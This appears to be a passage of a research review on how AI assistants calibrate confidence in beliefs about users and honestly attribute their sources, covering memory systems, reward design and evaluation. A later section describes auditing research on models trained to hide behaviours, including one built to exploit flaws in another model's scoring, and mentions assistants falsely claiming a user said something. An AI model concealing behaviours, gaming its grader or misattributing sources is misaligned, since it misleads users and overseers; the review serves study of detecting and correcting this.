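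Some of the propositions in Shaikh and colleagues' study would also fit many people. One was that a participant values their privacy, and another was that a participant is aware that investments can lose money. One participant suggested using the system "instead of asking for zodiac signs", and several compared it to an online personality quiz. Other propositions were much more specific, such as one about a participant's annoyance at notifications from a particular website.

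Comparing the system with its simpler versions doesn't control for this effect, because they also described the right person. A better test would mix in propositions about other participants. If people rated 76% of the propositions about themselves as accurate, but also 60% of those written about a stranger, much of the apparent accuracy would come from statements that fit almost anyone. "The user is vegetarian" is less open to this problem, because most people know whether it is true of them.

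### Guessing demographics

Attributes such as age and occupation are easier to check. *CONF-PROFILE* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) infers six such attributes for users of Douyin, a Chinese video platform, from what they watch, search for and post, and from any details in their public profiles. It tests the results on 1,000 users who had confirmed their details in a questionnaire.

To create training data, a language model profiled each user ten times and chose one of five verbal confidence levels for each guess. The researchers added up the confidence behind each answer and kept the answer with the highest total. They then divided these totals into five groups of roughly equal size, numbered 1 to 5. They call this step calibration, but that term usually means comparing confidence with the truth, which they didn't do here. About a fifth of the answers end up in the top group regardless of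 how many are right.

The levels were still informative. The table shows how often a smaller model trained on this data was right when it gave only answers at or above a given confidence level. It also shows the results for a version whose training used confidence levels that the model generated as it went along.

| Lowest level accepted | Answers correct | Answers correct, with self-generated confidence |
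|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 61% |
| 3 | 69% | 62% |
| 5 | 77% | 62% |

Accepting only answers at the top confidence level improved accuracy, but the share of attributes the model identified correctly fell from 85% to 30%. With self-generated confidence, the model learned to choose high levels almost all the time, so the levels gave a developer very little information.

Even at the top level, nearly a quarter of the answers were wrong. The researchers could have calibrated the levels by using the questionnaire to measure the accuracy of each one, so that level 5 meant 77% accuracy. They would probably have needed to do this separately for each attribute, because the model was much better at identifying gender than life stage.

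Even in more capable models, confidence can be a poor guide to whether a guess about a person is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying a teenager's writing. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Three of the others were more confident when they were wrong.

### Three ways to get a figure

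Developers can get a confidence figure from a language model in three main ways. They can ask the model whether the user is vegetarian and read the probability it gives to "yes" as its next token. They can also ask the question several times and count how often the answer is yes, or ask the model to state a figure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on token probabilities and poorly calibrated on the figures it states, or the reverse.

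Earlier studies disagreed about which method was best. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than the model's answer probabilities. In 2024, Ni and colleagues preferred token probabilities for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement between repeated answers worked better than stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* adds that training on human feedback can make token probabilities less reliable.

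Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that part of the disagreement may come from how researchers read token probabilities. They kept five open models' answers and stated confidence the same, and changed only the text that came before each answer when they measured its probability. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence scored 0.70 in both comparisons, so it did better than token probabilities only when they were measured after the bare question.

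Kim and Kang also asked models to rate their confidence in answers the researchers supplied. The models' figures barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. An assistant that reassesses an old memory entry faces a similar task, since it sees a claim without the work that led to it. This is a reason to record both the confidence and the evidence when the belief is first formed, though Kim and Kang ran this test on fairly small models.

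Repeated sampling can miss errors that a model makes consistently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that three extra answers all agreed with the original mistake in four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Claude Sonnet. If a model tends to assume that people who ask for vegetarian recipes are vegetarian, asking it ten times will mostly measure how consistently it makes that assumption.

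Stated figures work with any model, but they depend on the wording of the question. In the same study, switching between equivalent prompts moved 4% to 9% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

Some models also state much better confidence figures than others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

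Newer models are better calibrated on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model stated a confidence of about 98% for most of its answers to research questions and was correct about 82% of the time. Its Ultra version was 51 points too confident about the conjectures. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another, including inferences about users.

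Training can make confidence figures more accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar questions from 31% to 18% when confidence was estimated by repeated sampling. To test whether this carries over to beliefs about users, developers would need users to say which beliefs are true. Measuring the accuracy of one confidence level to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 checked beliefs. In Dash and colleagues' study, ChatGPT had saved about 32 memories per person, so developers would have to combine answers from many users, and those who agree to answer may not be typical.

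### Beliefs that are neither true nor false

Checking more answers won't calibrate the confidence in a belief if it is unclear what would make the belief true. "The user is adventurous" has this problem, and even "the user is vegetarian" does if the user eats fish twice a year. A confidence of 0.7 in such a belief could mean a 70% chance that the user fully fits the description, or near certainty that they mostly fit it.

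One solution is to turn the belief into a prediction, such as "the user would choose a vegetarian main course at a restaurant". The assistant needs this prediction to book a table, and can check it against the user's later choices. Kweon's probabilities are predictions of this kind, about whether a user will like a particular item.

For attitudes, it may be better to store a strength and the amount of evidence behind it. *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) updates a figure *C* with evidence weight *W* when new evidence of value *P* and strength *S* arrives:

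*C*_new = (*C* × *W* + *S* × *P*) / (*W* + *S*), and *W*_new = *W* + *S*

Suppose a user's liking for spicy food stands at 0.6 and they praise a hot curry (*P* = 1, *S* = 1). The figure rises to 0.73 if the earlier evidence has a weight of 2, but only to 0.62 if that evidence has a weight of 20. Storing only the 0.6 would hide this difference.

### Beliefs that expire

A belief can also become less likely without any new evidence. In Shaikh and colleagues' system, age affects only how high a proposition ranks in a search. The system multiplies the search score by exp(−2α × age in days), where α is the decay factor. As printed, this formula lowers the scores of propositions with a high factor faster, although the paper gives high factors to lasting facts. Liao and colleagues also reduce only the search ranking. In both systems, a search that finds an old belief returns it with its original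 confidence.

Singh proposes reducing the confidence itself, although the tests don't cover this part of the design. After a time *t*, the probability of each possible value becomes

*p*(*t*) = λᵗ × *p*(0) + (1 − λᵗ) × *u*

where λ is the share of confidence retained per unit of time and *u* is an equal share for each value. With two values, vegetarian and not vegetarian, *u* is 0.5. The table shows the result after a year if λ is 0.9 per month (an invented figure), and what would happen if confidence moved towards the 10% of users who are vegetarian instead.

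| Starting probability that the user is vegetarian | After a year, moving towards 50% | After a year, moving towards 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 63% | 34% |
| 10% | 39% | 10% |

In the second row, moving the confidence figure towards 50% makes an assistant that has learned nothing about a user's diet almost four times as confident that they are vegetarian, just because a year has passed. Moving the figure towards the share of vegetarians in the wider population avoids this.

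Confidence shouldn't decline gradually for every belief. The belief that the user needs dinner in Singapore should have an end date, and confidence in a date of birth shouldn't decline at all.

### Words or decimals?

Since the decimals are so unreliable, an assistant might do better with a few verbal levels. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses three. A preference is established if the user stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. The researchers asked people to choose between replies in 500 conversations, then examined how eight models replied in similar situations.

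| State of the preference | People who preferred a reply that simply acted on it | Model replies that mainly acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 9% | 59% |
| Revised | 6% | 52% |

When a preference was uncertain, people split about evenly between wanting the assistant to ask for more information, check the old preference or offer several options. The three levels therefore correspond to real differences in what people want. The models could usually recognise a suitable reply among four options, but often failed to write one.

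Levels such as "high" are also easier to define than numbers. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which infers how fictional characters like to communicate, defines each level by the kind of evidence it requires. A "high" rating requires the character's own behaviour and their reactions to others to agree across several scenes, and a person reviews anything rated lower. A reader can check whether the evidence meets the definition of "high", but can't check a bare 0.83 in the same way.

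Some systems calculate a decimal for confidence but use it only to choose between two actions. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) scores each piece of information on whether the user stated it, how specific it is and whether it fits what the system already knows. If the score is below 0.6, the system asks the user instead of saving the information. There seems to be no direct comparison of verbal levels and decimals for beliefs about users.

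In the restaurant example, three levels of confidence are enough. The assistant should book the steakhouse if the probability that the user is vegetarian is below 12.5%, book the vegetarian restaurant if it is above about 67%, and otherwise ask. Probabilities of 40% and 60% both lead it to ask. But other decisions have different thresholds, so it helps to keep the evidence and work out the level when the assistant needs it.

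Verbal levels work less well for rare but serious risks. With the earlier penalties of 1,000 points for a dangerous mistake and 1 for a question, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of an allergy is above 0.1%. "Low" could describe a chance above or below that threshold. A decimal could distinguish the two, but the tests above give no evidence that a model can reliably tell 0.1% from 1%. For allergies, a fixed rule to ask before ordering is safer than relying on a verbal level or a decimal.

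## How can honest attribution be trained?

An assistant can store the right source and a sensible confidence figure for a belief and still tell a user "you mentioned that you're vegetarian" when they never did. Training therefore has to teach the assistant to match its wording to the stored source. When it uses or explains a belief, it should mention the source only if that helps the user, and then correctly say "you told me", "I noticed" or "I'm guessing".

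| Situation | A good reply |
|---|---|
| The user has said "I'm vegetarian" and asks for a dinner recipe | A vegetarian recipe, without mentioning the source |
| The user has asked for two vegetarian recipes and now wants a restaurant | "I'm guessing from your recipe requests that you'd like good vegetarian options. Is that right?" |
| The user asks "Why do you think I'm vegetarian?" | "I noticed that you asked for vegetarian recipes twice. You didn't tell me that you were." |

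The first reply leaves out the source because Dey and colleagues found that most people prefer a reply that simply acts on an established preference. "I noticed" needs to stay separate from "I'm guessing" because users may accept what a system has seen about them but not what it has concluded, as Monteiro and colleagues point out.

### Where the labels come from

Developers need training examples in which they know the correct source of each belief. Invented dialogues are the easiest to produce. The script can have one user state their diet and another only ask for recipes, so the source labels are correct by design. But invented users tend to express themselves more neatly than real ones. A model trained on them may learn only the script's phrasing and then mislabel a real user's "I'm basically vegetarian now".

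System logs come from real conversations and show who typed what, and when. They don't show whether a belief follows from the text, so a person or another model has to judge that. Dash and colleagues used word matching and GPT-4o. The PreCoMem prompt written by Zhong and colleagues asks a model to apply three tests:

- Did the user say this in words, or is the model reading between the lines?
- Is it a concrete action, object or feeling, or an abstract trait or hidden goal?
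- Would ten people agree on it?

"Asked for a vegetarian lasagne recipe" passes all three, while "is vegetarian" fails at least the first and last. But the prompt puts statements and actions in the same category, so a model can't learn from the resulting labels when to say "you told me" and when to say "I noticed".

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which requires evidence for every claim in a memory and for every link between claims. If a user cooks vegetarian food and has a vegetarian sister, the judge should still reject "cooks vegetarian food for a sister" unless the conversation supports that link. Any mistakes the judge makes become errors in the training labels.

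These judges check whether a message supports a belief, not whether the model relied on it. *SelfCite* (2025) instead removes the cited text from the prompt and measures how much the probability of the model's statement changes. Rewarding the model based on that change teaches it to cite text that affected its answer. However, if either recipe request alone is enough to conclude that the user is vegetarian, removing one may change the probability very little. A developer would have to remove both to see that they mattered.

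Corrections from users are the best evidence of whether a belief is true, but weaker evidence of its source. "I'm not vegetarian" shows that the belief was false, although the assistant may have correctly called it a guess. "I never said that" directly labels the source, and the developer can check it against the log in case the user has forgotten. Most users won't correct anything, and their silence doesn't mean they agree. Users can also only correct guesses they can see, so penalising an assistant for each correction may teach it to keep using its guesses without mentioning them.

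### Training a model to write the record

HabitusMem comes closest to training a model on examples with source tags. It separates two jobs. A small model called the writer reads the user's history and current request, and writes a short list of beliefs. A larger model, which Lu and colleagues leave unchanged, then reads the list and answers the user. Each belief has four fields. In the running example, a good record after May might be:

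| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Cooks vegetarian food |
| Evidence | Requests on 3 and 10 March, remark in May |
| Scope | When cooking for a sister |
| Status | Active |

The writer is Qwen3.5-9B with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. Its training had three steps:

1. A larger model wrote 1,598 example memories for 799 personas, from which the writer learned the format.
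2. The writer trained on 18,529 examples that paired a history and a request with a suitable memory. The preference that mattered for the request, taken from the benchmark's own annotations, was at the top.
3. The writer trained on a mixture of four tasks: writing beliefs from a history, updating them when new messages arrive, selecting the ones a question needs, and selecting the exact details an action needs, such as a size or delivery address.

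In the second step's labels, the evidence field for the annotated preference always contains one of three fixed phrases: "user statement", "latest statement" or "user instruction", even though the benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, includes preferences that users only imply. The writer could therefore learn to put "user statement" beside something the user never stated, which is the error that attribution training should prevent. Lu and colleagues checked the format of the training records from the third step but not whether their content was true.

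HabitusMem was tested on 5,000 questions from PersonaMem-v2 and on 771 tasks from VitaBench 2.0, such as ordering a delivery. The tests were run with each of two models answering the user. For VitaBench, the table shows the share of tasks that the model completed in all four attempts.

| What the answering model received | PersonaMem-v2, Qwen | PersonaMem-v2, DeepSeek | VitaBench, Qwen | VitaBench, DeepSeek |
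|---|---|---|---|---|
| HabitusMem's records | 53.7% | 48.4% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| The same, trained without evidence, scope or status | 52.4% | 46.5% | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| Best other memory system | 48.9% | 43.8% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| The full history | 56.9% | 52.2% | 13.0% | 11.0% |

HabitusMem did better than the other memory systems and nearly matched the full history on the questions, using about one-sixtieth of the text. The extra fields contributed little to this, adding less than two percentage points on the questions. The version without them was more consistent on VitaBench, though its average score there was slightly lower. Training the writer to use the current request mattered far more. When Lu and colleagues withheld the request from the trained writer, accuracy on the questions fell to about 40% with Qwen and 34% with DeepSeek.

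The fields were more useful in 90 small tests that changed one detail of a history at a time. When a preference applied only with a partner present and the user was alone, Qwen answered correctly in all ten cases with the fields and in seven without them. DeepSeek answered correctly in only two, although the records included the condition. When users had withdrawn a preference, the writer recorded this all ten times, but Qwen followed the withdrawal once and DeepSeek twice. Training therefore has to cover both the writer and the model that talks to the user, which has to learn what the fields mean.

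One group of tests resembles the sister example. A user who has said they like jasmine tea buys some as a birthday gift for a sister, then asks what to buy for themselves. All ten memories of this kind recorded that the purchase was a gift, with or without the extra fields. The answering models usually recommended the same item anyway, which the test counted as wrong. This scoring is harsh, since the user had already expressed an interest in the item.

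### What a probability leaves out

HabitusMem stores no confidence figure. Lu and colleagues argue that status can express differences that the probability of a belief being true can't. Take the belief that a user loves modernist architecture:

| What the user says | Probability that the belief is true now | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| "Please forget that I love modernist architecture" | Still high | The assistant stops using the belief |
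| "I've gone off modernism" | Low | The belief becomes a fact about the past |
| "You misunderstood, I never liked it" | Low | The belief was wrong from the start |

A probability doesn't distinguish the second case from the third, and it doesn't change at all in the first. The argument is sound, but it only supports storing a status alongside the probability. The assistant still needs the probability because two active beliefs can have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99, and it should ask about the less certain one and act on the other.

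HabitusMem's statuses also don't cover the remark about the sister, which removes the grounds for a belief. "Retracted" means that the user asked the assistant to stop using the belief. This may not matter in practice, because HabitusMem writes new records from the conversation history whenever the history or the request changes. In June, the writer would process the March requests and the May remark together, and might never infer that the user is vegetarian. But the writer can read only part of a long history, and in the PersonaMem-v2 tests it kept the beginning, so it could miss a later correction. Each new request also took about 17 seconds on one graphics processor.

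### Why the right answer can be the wrong lesson

Suppose a user who asks for two vegetarian recipes is in fact vegetarian. A training example that rewards the assistant for confidently saying so rewards a true statement, but it also teaches the assistant to be more confident than two recipes justify.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 624 simulated users choosing flights. Each user had hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights, then learned which one the user preferred. The researchers trained models to imitate one of two teachers. An oracle always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other teacher used Bayes' rule to make the best guess from the user's earlier choices, so it was often wrong at first.

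| Model | Correct after five rounds, untrained | Taught by the oracle | Taught by the Bayesian guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian teacher reached 81%. The models learned more from its sensible guesses than from the correct answers, and the benefit carried over to hotel bookings and online shopping. *BayesBench* (2026) found that models without such training also failed to track the Bayesian answer reliably when inferring a user's type from film ratings.

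*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the trained Gemma models. The model taught by the Bayesian guesser made the same recommendation as its teacher 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model taught by the oracle. Copying the first model's internal beliefs into the second narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The teacher seems to have affected both what the models believed about the user and how well they used those beliefs.

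For attribution, this means labelling the March belief that the user is vegetarian as a guess with about 0.6 confidence, whatever the user later turns out to eat. But in the flight task, users always chose for themselves. A teacher for real conversations would have to allow for users who are joking or choosing for a sister or a guest, which is much harder to program.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

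Developers can also let a model write its own answers and reward the good ones, a method called reinforcement learning. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes a lucky guess worth as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* as well, and subtract the Brier score, the squared gap between *q* and the outcome:

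Reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If the true probability of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability. For a belief with a 60% chance of being true, the expected rewards are:

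| Stated confidence | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.27 | **0.36** | 0.27 | 0.20 |

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p*², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone would not encourage this, because a model could answer "the user is an astronaut", state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score.

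Some scoring rules would not work in place of the Brier score. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.07 when the model reports its confidence honestly, while an answer that is certain to be wrong gets 0 if the model reports 0% confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with several paragraphs of text that sometimes lacked the information needed to answer it. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets. ECE is the expected calibration error, so lower is better.

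| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the model trained only on correctness to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, reducing its ECE on similar questions from 0.37 to 0.34. Even after the new training, the error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. An assistant with this fault could be 0.7 confident that a user is vegetarian and 0.6 confident that the same user is not.

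For beliefs about users, a developer can check the source more easily than the truth, because the conversation is in the log.

### A reward for naming the source

Suppose a developer mainly wants to stop the model from falsely saying "you told me", and deducts 1 point each time it does. Let *s* be the probability that the user really did state the belief. Saying "you told me" then has an expected reward of −(1 − *s*), while saying "I'm guessing" always gets 0. Since "I'm guessing" never scores worse and scores better whenever there is any doubt, the model learns to call every belief a guess, even the user's own name.

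To repair this, the developer also has to penalise the opposite mistake. If a false "you told me" costs 3 points and calling a stated belief a guess costs 1, the model should say "you told me" when 3(1 − *s*) < *s*, which means when *s* is above 0.75. But it can now avoid both penalties by never mentioning a source. The reward therefore has to cover silence too, and to depend on whether the source matters to the user:

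| | Correct source | False "you told me" | Any other wrong source | No source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source matters | +1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| It doesn't matter | −0.2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

The point values here are invented. Suppose the source of a belief matters, and the user either stated the belief, with probability *s*, or didn't. Saying "you told me" then has an expected reward of 4*s* − 3, and saying "I'm guessing" has 1 − 2*s*. The first is higher when *s* is above two-thirds, and the better of the two always has a higher expected reward than silence about the source. Silence is best when the source doesn't matter. The developer still has to decide when it does, and a reasonable starting rule is that it matters when a guess changes the answer or when the user asks.

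Another option is to have the model give the probability that the user told it something, and use the Brier score to compare this with the log. A model that always answered 0 would lose a full point for every belief the user had stated. Code could then turn the probability into wording. Asking for this probability keeps the source of a belief separate from its truth. For example, after two recipe requests, the probability that the user stated their diet should be near 0, even though the probability that they are vegetarian is 0.6.

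With either reward, a model that gets a single total for its answer and its attribution may also stop using beliefs that are hard to attribute, even when they would improve the answer. OpenAI's work on "confessions" suggests scoring the two separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers, who explain that the confession is a second output "rewarded solely for honesty". Confessing doesn't reduce the reward the model earned for its main answer.

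An assistant could likewise produce a separate list of the beliefs it used and their sources. A grader could check the listed beliefs against the log, but would have little evidence of any that the assistant used but left out.

### Linking knowledge to documents

Earlier research on attribution concerned what a model learns in training. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on 100,000 documents about fictitious people, with an identifier for each document. They then taught it to cite identifiers for half the documents and tested it on the other half. When it answered a question correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time.

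This result depended on putting the identifier after every sentence. Putting it once at the end of each document worked poorly unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. The researchers suspect that the model otherwise linked the identifier to the whole document instead of to individual facts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved on to real text such as Wikipedia. They trained models to go from source to fact as well as from fact to source, which raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with putting identifiers at the end of each document.

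An assistant's beliefs about one user are normally in its memory store or the current conversation, so this training wouldn't show where the belief that the user is vegetarian came from. It might help the assistant cite a source for the general knowledge behind an inference, such as a survey of what vegetarians cook.

### Training models to describe their own habits

*Spilling the Beans* trains models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The training carried over to a different kind of test, in which the models admitted to hidden objectives. Similar training could teach an assistant to take back a false claim that the user told it something, although the training would first need examples of the assistant making such claims.

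In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model to have different known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter that made each copy describe its own behaviour. A second round of training taught the adapter to produce accurate reports rather than inaccurate ones.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have a worrying behaviour and have learned not to report it. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. But when a model had none of the behaviours used in training, the adapter often made it report some of them anyway. The adapter also struggled to find underlying causes. One model had 52 related habits, all meant to exploit flaws in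 how another model scored its answers. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without, but it never reported the goal behind them.

An adapter of this kind might get an assistant to report that it tends to assume people who ask for vegetarian recipes are vegetarian. Such a report would help a developer who wants to correct the tendency, but it wouldn't show whether the tendency produced a particular belief about a particular user. Some of the assistant's reports would also be false.

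*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) instead trains a separate system to read a model's activations and answer questions about the model. The system can accurately identify user attributes that the model has represented internally. This could reveal a guess that nobody wrote down, but a developer would still have to work out which messages led to it.

### Which methods researchers have tried on beliefs about users

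| Method | Tried on beliefs about users? | What the training or tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| HabitusMem | Yes | Preferences in two benchmarks |
| Bayesian teaching | Yes | Simulated users' choices, mainly of flights |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | Yes | User attributes, among other things |
| Brier-score rewards | No | Factual and mathematical questions |
| SelfCite | No | Citations of text in the prompt |
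| Source-aware training | No | Facts about fictitious people |
| Confessions and *Spilling the Beans* | No | Broken instructions, factual errors and hidden objectives |
| Introspection adapters | No | Behaviours that researchers had trained into models |

None of these methods trains an assistant to choose between "you told me", "I noticed" and "I'm guessing" in a reply. HabitusMem trains the model that writes the evidence field, but it doesn't train the model that talks to the user to use that field. The reward for naming a source is untested, though a developer could try it first on invented dialogues, where the correct source is known.

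## How can honest attribution be tested?

A developer who wants to reward an assistant for correctly saying "you told me" first has to measure how often it does so. One overall score won't do, because an assistant can be right about the user and wrong about how it knows. A useful test keeps five questions apart:

| Question | How to check | A failure in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the belief true? | Ask the user | The user eats meat |
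| Is the recorded source right? | Compare the record with the conversation log | The record labels "the user is vegetarian" as stated |
| Does the assistant report that source? | Compare its reply with the record | The label is "inferred", but the assistant replies "you mentioned it" |
| Does the source account for the belief? | Remove the cited messages and rerun the conversation | The assistant still concludes that the user is vegetarian |
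| Does the belief go when the source goes? | Withdraw the evidence after the assistant has stored the belief | The restaurant suggestions don't change after the remark about the sister |

The belief that a user is vegetarian can be true even if the assistant mislabeled its source. If the assistant wrongly labels the belief "stated" and later tells the user they said it, the reply matches the record but still misleads the user, so a team should also compare replies directly with the log.

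The last two questions differ in timing. An assistant that never sees the recipe requests may never form the belief, but one that has already stored the belief may keep it after the user explains who the food was for.

### Scoring 200 labels

Suppose a team writes conversations that should produce 200 beliefs, with a known source for each, and then looks at the assistant's labels. (The figures are invented.)

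| Correct source | Labelled stated | Labelled observed | Labelled inferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 95 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Observed | 4 | 30 | 6 | 40 |
| Inferred | 15 | 3 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 114 | 33 | 53 | 200 |

The assistant gets 167 labels right, an accuracy of 83.5%. But 19 of its 114 "stated" labels are false, so about one in six of its "you told me" claims would be wrong. It labels 15 of the 60 inferences, or a quarter, as "stated". That rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 37%, and the team would need nearly 300 inferences to measure it to within five percentage points.

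Accuracy also depends on the mix of stated and inferred beliefs. Users had stated about 77% of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined. If the rest are counted as inferences, the same assistant would score 89% on this mix while still labelling a quarter of its inferences as stated. An assistant that labelled everything as stated would score 77%.

A measure called macro F1 partly corrects for this. For each label, it combines the share of the assistant's uses of that label that are correct with the share of beliefs needing that label that the assistant finds. It then averages the results across labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Here it is 82%. The gap between accuracy and macro F1 can be much wider in practice. The model that Zhan and colleagues chose to label memories automatically had an accuracy of 96.2% but a macro F1 of 77.5%.

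Macro F1 treats all attribution errors alike, but telling users they said something they didn't is worse than presenting something they did say as the assistant's guess. The results should therefore report the share of false "you told me" claims separately.

### Conversations that differ only in the source

A team can test whether the source of a belief has any effect on the assistant by writing several versions of one conversation. In one, the user writes "I'm vegetarian". In the others, the user only asks for vegetarian recipes, a cousin's email says the user is vegetarian, or the assistant suggests this and the user doesn't respond. Everything else stays the same, including the user's later request for a restaurant.

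Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs on this principle, from 50 conversations and seven ways of misreading a source, such as treating the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. Their results also show that a test has to count the claims an assistant leaves out. When a claim's source didn't justify relying on it, the models stored the claim with too much authority 18% of the time, stored it with its limits intact 8% of the time and didn't store it at all 74% of the time. GPT-5.5 made no such errors with one set of instructions based on Mem0, but only because it stored none of the 350 claims.

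The assistant's records need a format that a program can check. The extraction prompt in *MemBubble* (2026) tells the model to mark each memory as "direct" or "indirect" and to copy the supporting words exactly from the user's message. A program can confirm that the quotation is real, but not that it supports the belief. It would accept "vegetarian lasagne recipe" as the quotation for "the user is vegetarian", so a person still has to check the label. *DyadMem* adds a useful rule that the correct answers must never turn a user's suspicion or plan into a fact. For example, the correct answer for "I might be allergic to shellfish" should keep the "might".

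### Asking again later

A team should test attribution in the original conversation, in a later one, and after consolidation has replaced the conversation with short entries. In the word-pair task, models that recognised their own words straight away often failed after 10 or 20 pairs, so an immediate test would miss much of the problem.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, come closest to testing honest attribution. They wrote 56 long histories in which a fact, such as the user's gym or a project deadline, might change. Some changes came from reliable sources, and others from rumours, outdated tools or the assistant's own mistakes. Six memory systems processed each history one session at a time, and the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered questions using what each system had kept. The source score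 covers questions about who introduced a piece of information and whether a competing claim had been accepted.

| What the model could read | All questions | Source score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant sessions | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| The full history | 88.8% | 66.1% |
| A-MEM | 88.4% | 64.5% |
| Cognee | 81.7% | 64.5% |
| LangMem | 65.2% | 46.8% |
| Graphiti (Zep) | 62.5% | 41.9% |
| MemoryOS | 60.3% | 33.9% |
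| Mem0 | 41.5% | 17.7% |

Questions about sources were harder than other questions even with the full history. Ding and Wu also read through the wrong answers about who had introduced something. In six to nine of these errors for every memory system, the model missed a source that was in the retrieved memory. The number of errors where the source was missing from that memory varied far more, from one for Cognee to 20 for Mem0. The large differences between systems therefore come from what they keep, and a better answering model wouldn't recover the missing sources.

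A team can find where an assistant lost the source of a belief by asking each question three times. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compares a system's normal answers with those based only on the relevant original messages and those based only on the entries made from them. If the assistant attributes a belief correctly from the messages but not from the entries, consolidation lost the source. If it succeeds with the entries but fails in normal use, the search probably didn't find them.

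### "When did I tell you that?"

Users sometimes ask leading questions about sources. For example, a user who never mentioned being vegetarian might ask, "When did I tell you I was vegetarian?" An obliging assistant may make up a date. The right answer is that the user never said so, and that the assistant guessed from two recipe requests.

Models do much worse when a question presupposes an outdated belief about the user. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that an old belief about a user no longer holds. In one example, a user who cycled to work later broke a leg. The direct question is whether the user still commutes by bike, and the misleading one is a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". On the easier half of the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of the misleading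 ones. GPT-5.4 scored 35% on the direct questions and 2% on the misleading ones.

Finding the right evidence didn't prevent this. The memory system LightMem retrieved the newer information for 77.5% of the misleading questions, but still answered 99% of those questions wrong.

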